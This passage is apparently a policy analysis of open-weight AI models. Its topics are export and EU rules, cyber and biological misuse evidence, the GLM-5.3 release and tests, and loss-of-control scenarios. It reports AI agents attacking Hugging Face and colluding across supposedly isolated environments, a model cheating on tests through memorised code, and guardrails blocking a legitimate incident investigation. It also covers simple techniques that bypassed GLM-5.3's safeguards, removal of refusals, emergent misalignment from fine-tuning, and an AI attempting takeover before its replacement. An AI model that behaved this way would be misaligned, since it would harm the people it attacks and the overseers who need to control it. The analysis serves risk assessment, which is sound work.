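The American government has not restricted the publication of open weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on them. Reports emerged a year later that the voluntary review of frontier models would exempt open-weight ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that open models should be subject to the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones.

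The US government treats Chinese models mainly as a commercial and security threat. By mid-October 2026 it had not put their developers on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign firms. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences against copying, and support for American competitors. A procurement ban may protect a government office from a badly behaved model, but it doesn't stop an attacker from downloading one.

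China may do more to restrict open weights than the United States, for different reasons. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says the options included barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai as a "historic opportunity", according to the Atlantic Council. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a system that reconciles the two positions, in which basic models would be released freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

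On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed through a developer's service. The American government has done nearly the reverse, restricting access to a hosted model but not to published weights. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules.

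The draft is about keeping valuable technology and state secrets in China, so it might allow a model that is dangerous in biology but contains nothing secret. It also hasn't stopped open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have predicted a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, but open releases have continued. If the security review becomes law and covers misuse, it could matter more than anything the US government does, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

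### The European rules on open weights

The European Union imposes the most explicit legal duties. Its AI Act has specific rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough that a failure or misuse could do large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule. The developer must tell the European Commission about the model, test it (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

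The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Any company, European or foreign, that publishes a frontier model in Europe therefore has the same basic duties as a closed developer. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining companies in August 2026 for breaking these rules.

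The rules are harder to enforce once a model's weights are published. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and a closed developer can comply by switching off its service. A developer of open weights can only take down its own download page. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. The threshold makes sense for a small business that adapts a model to its own records, but it leaves the original developer to foresee tampering and test for it before release. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that existing rules aren't equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards anyone can bypass.

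The European duties are still valuable because they apply when a developer decides whether to publish, the only step that every attacker depends on. How much they achieve will depend on whether the Commission expects developers to test altered copies and whether it would tell a company not to publish. A developer could also skip the European market, though people in Europe could still get the file elsewhere.

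### Are the outer layers strong enough?

Critics of open releases object that these safeguards are weak or voluntary where they exist, and that many countries lack them. The objection is largely correct for biology. An attacker in a country with strict rules can download a model made in a second country, run it in a third and try to order materials from a fourth. If the fourth country doesn't screen orders, a virus made with those materials can still spread to countries that do.

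A developer gains customers and influence from publishing a model, while hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers have to deal with the consequences. A company that relies on safeguards it neither runs nor pays for has little reason to check whether they work. Making developers contribute to DNA screening or software repair would shift some of this burden to them, though it might discourage small developers whose models add little danger.

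Supporters can reply that society needs safeguards outside the model even if every company stops publishing weights. People can trick or steal closed models, and the models that are already public will stay public. Screening DNA orders also protects against an expert who uses no AI. A government can require screening with an ordinary law, whereas nobody yet knows how to make alignment survive a determined tamperer.

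The case for safeguards outside the model is a good reason to build them, but not to publish a model that would be dangerous without them. If a developer expects DNA suppliers to stop an attacker who has removed the model's refusals, the suppliers must already be screening orders properly when the weights are released. A screening law passed two years later will help against later attacks, but attackers will have had access to the weights in the meantime.

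## Misuse scenarios: cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks and biological attacks face different defences. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network needs an unpatched flaw, and the hospital can recover if it has backups. Starting an epidemic with a model's help takes materials, laboratory skill and months of undisturbed work, but if the attempt succeeds, it may be impossible to respond fast enough.

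| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Criminals, spies and activists, many of whom attack again and again | A small group or a lone person who wants mass deaths, or a state |
| What the model contributes | Labour and expertise at almost every stage | Planning, explanation and help with failed laboratory work |
| What stays hard | Finding unrepaired flaws, escaping notice, collecting the money | Getting materials, doing the physical work, keeping it secret |
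| Scale of harm | Mostly money and disruption, occasionally deaths | Few or no deaths in most past attempts, millions in the worst case |
| Who gains from better models | Depends on how fast people repair software | Probably attackers, if the disease is contagious |

### What a model contributes to a cyberattack

A criminal who extorts money from a company has to choose a target, get in through a software flaw or a stolen password, spread through the network, copy or lock the data, and collect a payment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people used the company's closed Claude models for such work. Anthropic's investigators think commentators worry too much about AI that writes exploits and too little about AI that speeds up the other stages. In their cases, a lone activist and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims. A year earlier,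 such campaigns would have needed a team of skilled people.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes a similar argument about open models. He writes that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that agents running privately could help with many tasks at once. In the earlier phishing example, a model that only wrote the emails allowed about 11% more scams for the same budget, while an agent that halved the cost of every stage would double the number of scams.

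An attacker still has to evade security teams that watch for unusual activity, and turn stolen data into money without being caught. Running a frontier model privately also takes expensive machines, though a criminal can steal computing time on someone else's.

Most cyberattacks cause financial damage rather than deaths. The White House estimated that NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. However, a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, contributed to a patient's death. An attack on a power grid could kill many more people, though a single such attack would fall far short of Bostrom's definition of devastation.

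### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the clearest test so far of what happens when a company publishes a model it knows is good at hacking. Z.ai trained it to hack by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Only selected security partners could use the model during the two weeks between its announcement and the release of its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best models for exploiting flaws.

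Z.ai ran three safeguards on its own service. One blocked abusive requests before they reached the model, another checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and the third was training the model to refuse. Z.ai said at the launch that only the training would still work once the weights were open, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报.

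Baptista and Chen report for Reuters on Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The two models were about level at finding flaws, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of developing attacks, Mythos 5 finished 181 tasks within two hours, against 105 for GLM-5.3. After six hours, Mythos 5 had finished 247 and GLM-5.3 had finished 130. On these figures, a defender with access to the best closed model still had a considerable advantage over an attacker with GLM-5.3.

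### What outside testers found

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's report, published on 29 September, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the company's restricted model, on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

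Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown flaw in a browser, and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack exploiting it worked. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an automated French news summary, adds that a smaller version of the model built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, and that copies without safeguards were already circulating a month after release.

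Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly missed all this. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute gave GLM-5.3 one try at each of ExploitBench's 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code. On the first run, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor. The institute found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the tasks. The institute then changed three settings in the software that passed the model its instructions and its own earlier reasoning, and ran the test again.

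| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest level of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

This is close to Z.ai's own score of about 8.7 points. CAISI measured 9.8, but it took the best of three tries. The corrected run of all 41 tasks would have cost about $680 at Z.ai's prices. Four weeks earlier, on 2 October, the same institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It reached that conclusion because the newest open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2. A government that gets two weeks with a model before release could easily make the mistake that the Japanese testers caught.

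None of these scores shows that GLM-5.3 can take over an up-to-date computer by itself. The institute ran the browser's code engine alone, without the sandbox that confines an attack in a real browser. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen solutions during training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test that makes this worry more serious. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, because a model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed.

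Memory can't explain every result, though, because the browser flaw that Anthropic's researchers found was new. Irregular also tested the model on 13 long attacks against simulated networks, where it had to choose a route, coordinate several machines and recover from failures. The model completed three of them at least once. Irregular had recorded no better result for an open-weight model, although AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

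### Anthropic's objection to the safeguards

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards switched on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, and GLM-5.2 already cost roughly half as much to run as its closed rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Reporting that a cheaper competitor is dangerous may help Anthropic keep customers. But two government institutes that sell no models confirmed how capable GLM-5.3 is, and Irregular's result supports the finding about safeguards, because the published model refused none of the 13 attacks.

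The comparison with Claude shows what an attacker faces when choosing between Claude and Z.ai's model, which is what matters to potential victims. It doesn't show that Anthropic's alignment training is better than Z.ai's, because Anthropic can also add filters to Claude that a downloaded model doesn't have.

The weak refusals may also matter less than Anthropic suggests. Nobody needed to undo GLM-5.3's alignment to misuse it. But if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse far more firmly, someone would probably have removed those refusals and shared the modified model. Firmer refusals would have slowed casual attackers for a while, but serious criminals gained mostly from the model's capabilities.

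### Z.ai's case for publishing

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield." It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan code for the maintainers of open-source projects.

Stricter refusals can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 shows. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, the company wanted an AI model to help investigate, but the guardrails on American frontier models blocked the work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, as Shen (2026) also reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. Investigating a break-in means handling malicious code and retracing the attacker's steps, which can look the same as preparing an attack when only a single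 conversation is visible. A registration scheme can tell the two apart by checking who is asking, but a company under attack doesn't have time to register, and a small firm may not qualify.

A defender who runs the model locally also avoids sending private code or a list of unrepaired weaknesses to another company. A hospital or water utility in a country that American companies don't serve may have no other way to get a model this good.

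Z.ai has a commercial interest too. 证券时报 reports that a month after the launch, the security industry had become the first to bring in substantial revenue for GLM-5.3, and 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products. Many of them are large firms that could have obtained supervised access. Z.ai's scanning offer to maintainers also shows that a company can help small defenders without publishing weights. The case for publishing weights is strongest for people who need to work privately or urgently. Such people exist, but nobody has counted them or compared the harm they prevented with the harm attackers did.

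### Recorded attacks with open and closed models

Attackers were using open-weight models before GLM-5.3. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that it linked to a Russian military hacking group. LameHug used an open-weight Qwen model to write the commands for collecting files from a victim's machine. The model ran on Hugging Face's service, so in this case Hugging Face could have cut off access. A month later, the security company ESET announced the first AI-driven ransomware, which used OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model and was later found to be a prototype from researchers at New York University.

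In August 2026, in the same week that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios gives no further detail, so it is unclear whether the agents used an open-weight model. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out its instructions, and the program can be open-source even if the model is closed. The attack is therefore evidence about automation, but not necessarily about open weights.

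Most of the public evidence about GLM-5.3 since its release has come from tests. Japan's institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud machines they had hijacked, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't say which model or when. Defenders should expect this arrangement, because the victim pays for the hardware and no model developer sees the requests.

The record for closed models is much more detailed. Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, AI agents changed it until the software no longer detected it. The group stole designs from drone makers and more than 300,000 identity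 records from a North African government agency. In another operation, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic could describe these operations because the requests passed through its computers. Similar requests to a private copy of GLM-5.3 would leave no record outside the attacker's machine. Investigators would see the break-in but might never learn that a model was involved. The reported cases therefore don't show that people misuse closed models more often than open ones.

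The same report shows the limits of monitoring. One attacker stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Many of the operations had done serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. Banning an account also achieves less when the attacker can switch to another good model. The attackers in the report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos or Fable. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 was better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, so a banned hacker can now download a model that is at least as good at that task.

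### Who gains when both sides have the same tool?

A programmer and a hacker can ask the same model to search the same code for flaws. If the programmer finds a flaw first and fixes it, nobody can ever exploit it. This is the main reason to hope that better models will eventually make software safer.

Whether they do depends on how long repairs take. Suppose attackers discover a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* per month and defenders at a rate of *d*, and that once defenders know about it, they need *L* months to write a fix and get users to install it. If discoveries happen at random and independently, the chance that users are protected before any attacker finds the flaw is

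*d*/(*a* + *d*) × e^(−*aL*).

The first part is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The second is the chance that no attacker finds it while defenders are repairing it. The numbers below are invented.

| | *a* | *d* | *L* | Chance that users are protected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 months | 49% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 3 months | 3% |
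| Repairs also speed up to one month | 1 | 2 | 1 month | 25% |
| Repairs also become ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 0.3 months | 49% |

If attackers and defenders have the same tool, defenders are as likely as before to find a flaw first, but they are much worse off unless repairs speed up too. This makes the backlog of unpatched flaws in Project Glasswing more worrying than any single test score. But if a company searches its code before selling a product, the flaws it finds and fixes never reach users. New software may therefore become safer while old equipment that nobody updates becomes more dangerous.

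The formula is too favorable to defenders in one respect, because it ignores how a published fix helps attackers before users install it. Researchers at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and it built working exploits for eight of the flaws without human help. With 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The researchers found that Anthropic's publicly available models could also do some of this with their safeguards turned off. The need for reverse-engineering expertise used to give users who update slowly weeks of protection, but they can no longer count on it.

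Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals will fail. It predicts that everyone will eventually be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing public and private systems. This is a convincing argument about priorities over several years, but a weaker one against delaying a particular release, because the extra months would give defenders time to secure those systems.

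### What a biological attack would take

Few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who have tried to use biological weapons have mostly failed. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. It had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks killed nobody. Its failures are evidence that written instructions aren't enough. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical judgement such as recognising that a culture looks wrong. People usually acquire it by working beside someone who has it.

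A language model could matter because it can answer questions during the work. When a procedure fails, a beginner can describe or photograph the result and the model can suggest what to change, whereas a textbook describes only how the procedure should go. The model can also explain papers, help plan the project and encourage a discouraged amateur to continue. It can't supply materials, so DNA screening still matters, and it can't handle equipment or stop neighbours from noticing the work.

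The scale of harm from a biological weapon depends mostly on whether the disease spreads from person to person. Anthrax doesn't, and the anthrax letters mailed in the US in 2001 killed five people. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is the death of 15% of the world's population, about eighty times as many people, so even a pandemic worse than COVID-19 could fall far short of it.

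### How much do models help novices?

Written tests were the first to alarm many biologists. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. This shows that a model can have knowledge experts find hard to look up, but not that a beginner could use it.

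Trials with people give more direct evidence of how much a model would help an attacker. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had a small number of participants write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out a meaningful danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a broader test with eight sets of computer-based problems. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts had also taken four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

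Laboratory work gave a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use leading language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group.

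The researchers found hints of a smaller benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A 1.4-fold gain at each of five independent steps would have led people with models to finish the whole sequence about five times as often. They didn't, so either the true gain was smaller or the models didn't help with the steps that stopped most people.

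This trial is the best evidence that good written answers from a model don't quickly enable a beginner to do a biologist's work, but it has two weaknesses. So few participants finished that it couldn't have detected a modest increase in the success rate, and even a modest increase matters if the result is a pandemic. The models also date from mid-2025. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than years, so the best open models in December 2026 are probably more capable than any the participants used. A new trial with current models and participants who have had some training would be more useful than another written test.

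Even the results from written tasks don't show how much open weights add to the risk. In the trial of computer-based problems, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. So at that time, a novice with a few questions had little reason to look for a copy with the safeguards removed. Someone who needed help every day for months would have more reason to look for one if the developer of a closed model was likely to notice the misuse.

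### What a closed developer can notice

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of activity, including biological misuse, hacking and fraud. The company disrupted the activity it describes and shared information with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. In the biological cases, as in the hacking cases, people used its ordinary models, not Mythos or Fable.

A single question about growing a virus may come from a student. A user is more suspicious if they ask hundreds of questions over several months, report failed experiments, try to hide their purpose and show no link to a university or company. A long project therefore gives the developer of a closed model many chances to intervene, but the developer loses all of them if the attacker moves to a private copy of an open-weight model.

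Anthropic's report can't show how many people misused its models undetected, and somebody who divides a project among several services is harder to spot. The report also serves Anthropic's interest in showing that closed models are safer. Still, monitoring is an advantage of closed weights that doesn't depend on the model refusing anything, because investigators can act on a conversation in which every answer was harmless by itself.

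### Why a response to an epidemic may come too late

A software company that learns about a flaw can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but vaccines can't be developed and given to people that quickly. After Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, it took almost eleven months for any country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, and that was far faster than for any earlier vaccine. Better models may shorten the design stage, but testing, manufacturing and administering a vaccine would still take time.

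Cases of a contagious disease multiply. Suppose doctors recognise an outbreak when 100 people have caught the disease. The table shows how that total would grow if it doubled every five days, and if masks, testing and quarantine slowed the doubling to every ten days.

| Time since doctors noticed | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | about 100,000 | 3,200 |
| 100 days | about 105 million | about 100,000 |

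Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, so the largest number is too high for most diseases. Even so, a vaccine that arrives on day 100, the target some governments have adopted for future pandemics, would be too late to prevent a disaster in the faster case, though not in the slower one. Measures that work against an unknown disease on the first day, such as stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air, could therefore matter more than a model that designs vaccines.

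Attackers and defenders also use biological models differently. Finding a software flaw helps whichever side finds it, but a biological attacker needs only one pathogen, while defenders have to protect billions of people against whichever one is used. A failed hack may also reveal a flaw that the victim then repairs, whereas a failed biological attempt doesn't make people less vulnerable to the next one.

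Biology does favour the defenders before an attack. Each attempt is slow and physical, and few people try, so an obstacle that stops most of them makes everyone much safer. Filtering the training data also works better for virology than for hacking. A developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at hacking and be much more careful about publishing one that is good at virology.

### Who worries most about each scenario?

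Amodei says biology worries him most. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill as many people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. People who share this view accept that a biological attack is improbable in any given year. If open weights added a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, the expected toll would be 15,000 deaths a year, even though almost every year would pass without visible sign of the danger.

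Security specialists such as Saxe rank hacking above biological weapons because criminals are already numerous, well organised and quick to adopt profitable tools. Governments have published more tests of open models' hacking capabilities than of their biological capabilities, but this doesn't show that hacking is the greater danger. The difference arises partly because a computer can check whether an exploit works, while a realistic test of biological help takes a laboratory, months of work and many volunteers. Officials may also prefer not to publish what they learn about biology.

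Supporters of open weights also tend to draw on the cyber case, because their best evidence is there. Hugging Face did need an open model, and a patch protects people everywhere. Their argument is weakest when they extend it to contagious diseases, where broad access to a model does little to speed up the slow parts of the defence. Opponents make the reverse mistake when they treat a working browser exploit as a step towards a pandemic. GLM-5.3 had been public for more than three months by early December 2026. If repairs fall behind, the damage from models like it will probably grow attack by attack, and people will have chances to respond along the way, whereas they might have only one chance to respond to a biological attack.

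## Loss-of-control scenarios

In a loss of control, an AI system pursues its own goals, whereas in the attacks described so far a person picks the target and a model helps. The extreme case is a takeover, where AI systems gain so much power over computers, weapons or institutions that humans can't win it back. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

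### Could an open-weight model take over where a closed one would not?

AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and broken out of environments meant to confine them, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) treats full escape as still hypothetical. The best-known case so far, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, involved closed models, which *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, more capable OpenAI model. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other and that about 700 joined the attack.

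A rogue closed model would have to copy its weights out of a guarded data centre to survive a shutdown. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so a rogue copy needs only a machine to run on. If a rogue closed model couldn't steal its own weights, it could instead install an open-weight model on hijacked machines and set it to work on the same goal.

The most capable models are closed, so a closed model will probably be the first to reach the level of ability a takeover requires. A takeover would therefore depend on an open-weight model only if the closed models at that level were aligned or well guarded but failed to contain the open one.

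An open-weight model could become hostile in three ways, and the ease of undoing alignment matters for only two of them.

| How the model becomes hostile | Does easy removal of alignment matter? | Would keeping the weights closed help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately gives it hostile goals | Yes | Yes, unless somebody steals the weights or tricks the model |
| Careless retraining makes it misaligned | Yes, though nobody means to remove anything | Partly, since some closed developers sell fine-tuning |
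| The developer never aligned it | No | Only in that the developer can switch it off |

### Someone gives the model hostile goals

In April 2023 somebody set up an agent called ChaosGPT, which ran on OpenAI's closed GPT-4, and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further. The model was far too weak for the task, but the episode shows that at least one person was willing to give an AI agent that goal.

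Someone who does this with a capable model needs less skill than a terrorist who uses a model as an adviser, because they only have to start the agent and it does the planning. They also don't need a coherent motive, and might act out of spite, on a dare, or because they think AI deserves to replace us. By the earlier arithmetic, the chance that somebody makes an attempt rises with the number of people who could.

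A tamperer who wants a model to pursue a goal for weeks with nobody directing it has to remove its good values as well as its refusals. A model that merely complies may still stop and ask for instructions, or put little effort into the task. Experiments on accidental misalignment suggest that surprisingly few training examples can change a model's general character, but they haven't shown that the resulting model would keep pursuing a goal for that long.

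Good alignment doesn't rule out this route if it means following the owner's orders. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd predicts that the first AIs with general human-level ability will probably follow their owners' orders. If such AIs spread, each owner has to worry that another will attack first. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but Herd thinks the first attacker would probably win by hiding while its AI rapidly improved itself. A vicious owner could get such an AI by altering an open-weight model, though a state or company that trains its own model wouldn't need to.

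### Careless retraining

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions that weren't about code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the faulty code alone can't explain it.

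The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions and 6% on a set of 48. The researchers chose the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards because those questions showed interesting behaviour.

The same paper offers an explanation. A pretrained model has been trained on text by many sorts of people, and it seems to have an internal pattern for a malicious character before anyone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens that pattern. When the researchers blocked the pattern during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had had no such training, the rate rose as high as 45.4%. If this is right, a tamperer only has to bring out a malicious character that is already in the model. A school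 that fine-tunes the mathematics tutor on proofs with careless errors might bring it out by accident.

Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, twice each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became clearly worse in both runs, and three others did so in one run.

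Those two models were DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and a Qwen model with 235 billion. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are larger than either. If susceptibility grows with size, the open-weight models that matter most for loss of control are also the ones whose alignment is easiest to damage by accident. But Schreiber and Goldstein tested only twelve models, and they also found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, so size may not be the only factor.

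A more hopeful finding is that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping training earlier would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. A company can therefore protect itself by testing the model at intervals during training, but careless companies won't run these tests and so won't know when to stop.

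Other studies question what the tests measure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. After controlling for answer length, they also found little support for earlier reports that a small amount of good training quickly reversed the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will give misaligned answers to afterwards.

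In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 sets of training data. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, hostility to humans and flattery, and found that two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. The difference matters for loss of control because a model that gives reckless medical advice is no closer to a takeover than it was before. They cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control, while models trained on wrong advice mostly gave harmful recommendations.

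This evidence does not show that careless retraining produces an AI that would try to take over. The tests have models answer questions or finish sentences, and a model that writes a violent sentence may have no plan to do anything. A company would also soon notice if its customer-service agent recommended crimes. Accidents of this kind seem more likely to produce obviously broken models than ones that hide their intentions. They are still a concern because people fine-tune open-weight models a very large number of times, and a more capable model with the same fault might conceal it better.

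### The model was never aligned

If the published model already has bad values, it can cause harm without anyone undoing its alignment. Every copy has the fault, including those that hospitals and schools run exactly as the developer intended. Tamper resistance would make the problem worse by making those values harder to correct.

OpenAI surely didn't want its models to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Developers of open-weight models also use reinforcement learning heavily, so they could make the same mistake. But a company that noticed the mistake after publishing the weights could correct it only in the next release.

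A misaligned model might try to take control early and fail, which would give people warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI which expects its developer to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. An open-weight model would have less reason to hurry, since copies of it will still exist in ten years. But its chances would also get worse as newer models overtook it, so this difference could be small.

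### Alexander's argument

In an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model against either misuse or loss of control. After considering two possible futures, he still doesn't think open weights add much to the danger of a takeover.

In the first scenario, nobody learns to align AI. He thinks this describes the present, so he sees no sense in picturing responsible companies whose good work hobbyists will ruin. The companies' own models are more capable and would become dangerous sooner.

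In the second scenario, the leading companies do learn to align their models. Alexander estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by about six months, which is at the upper end of most of the measurements described earlier, and he expects that lead to last. Aligned closed models would then have half a year to warn people about the first dangerous open-weight model, prepare for it and plan a strategy. He adds that the balance between attack and defence would favour our side even after that.

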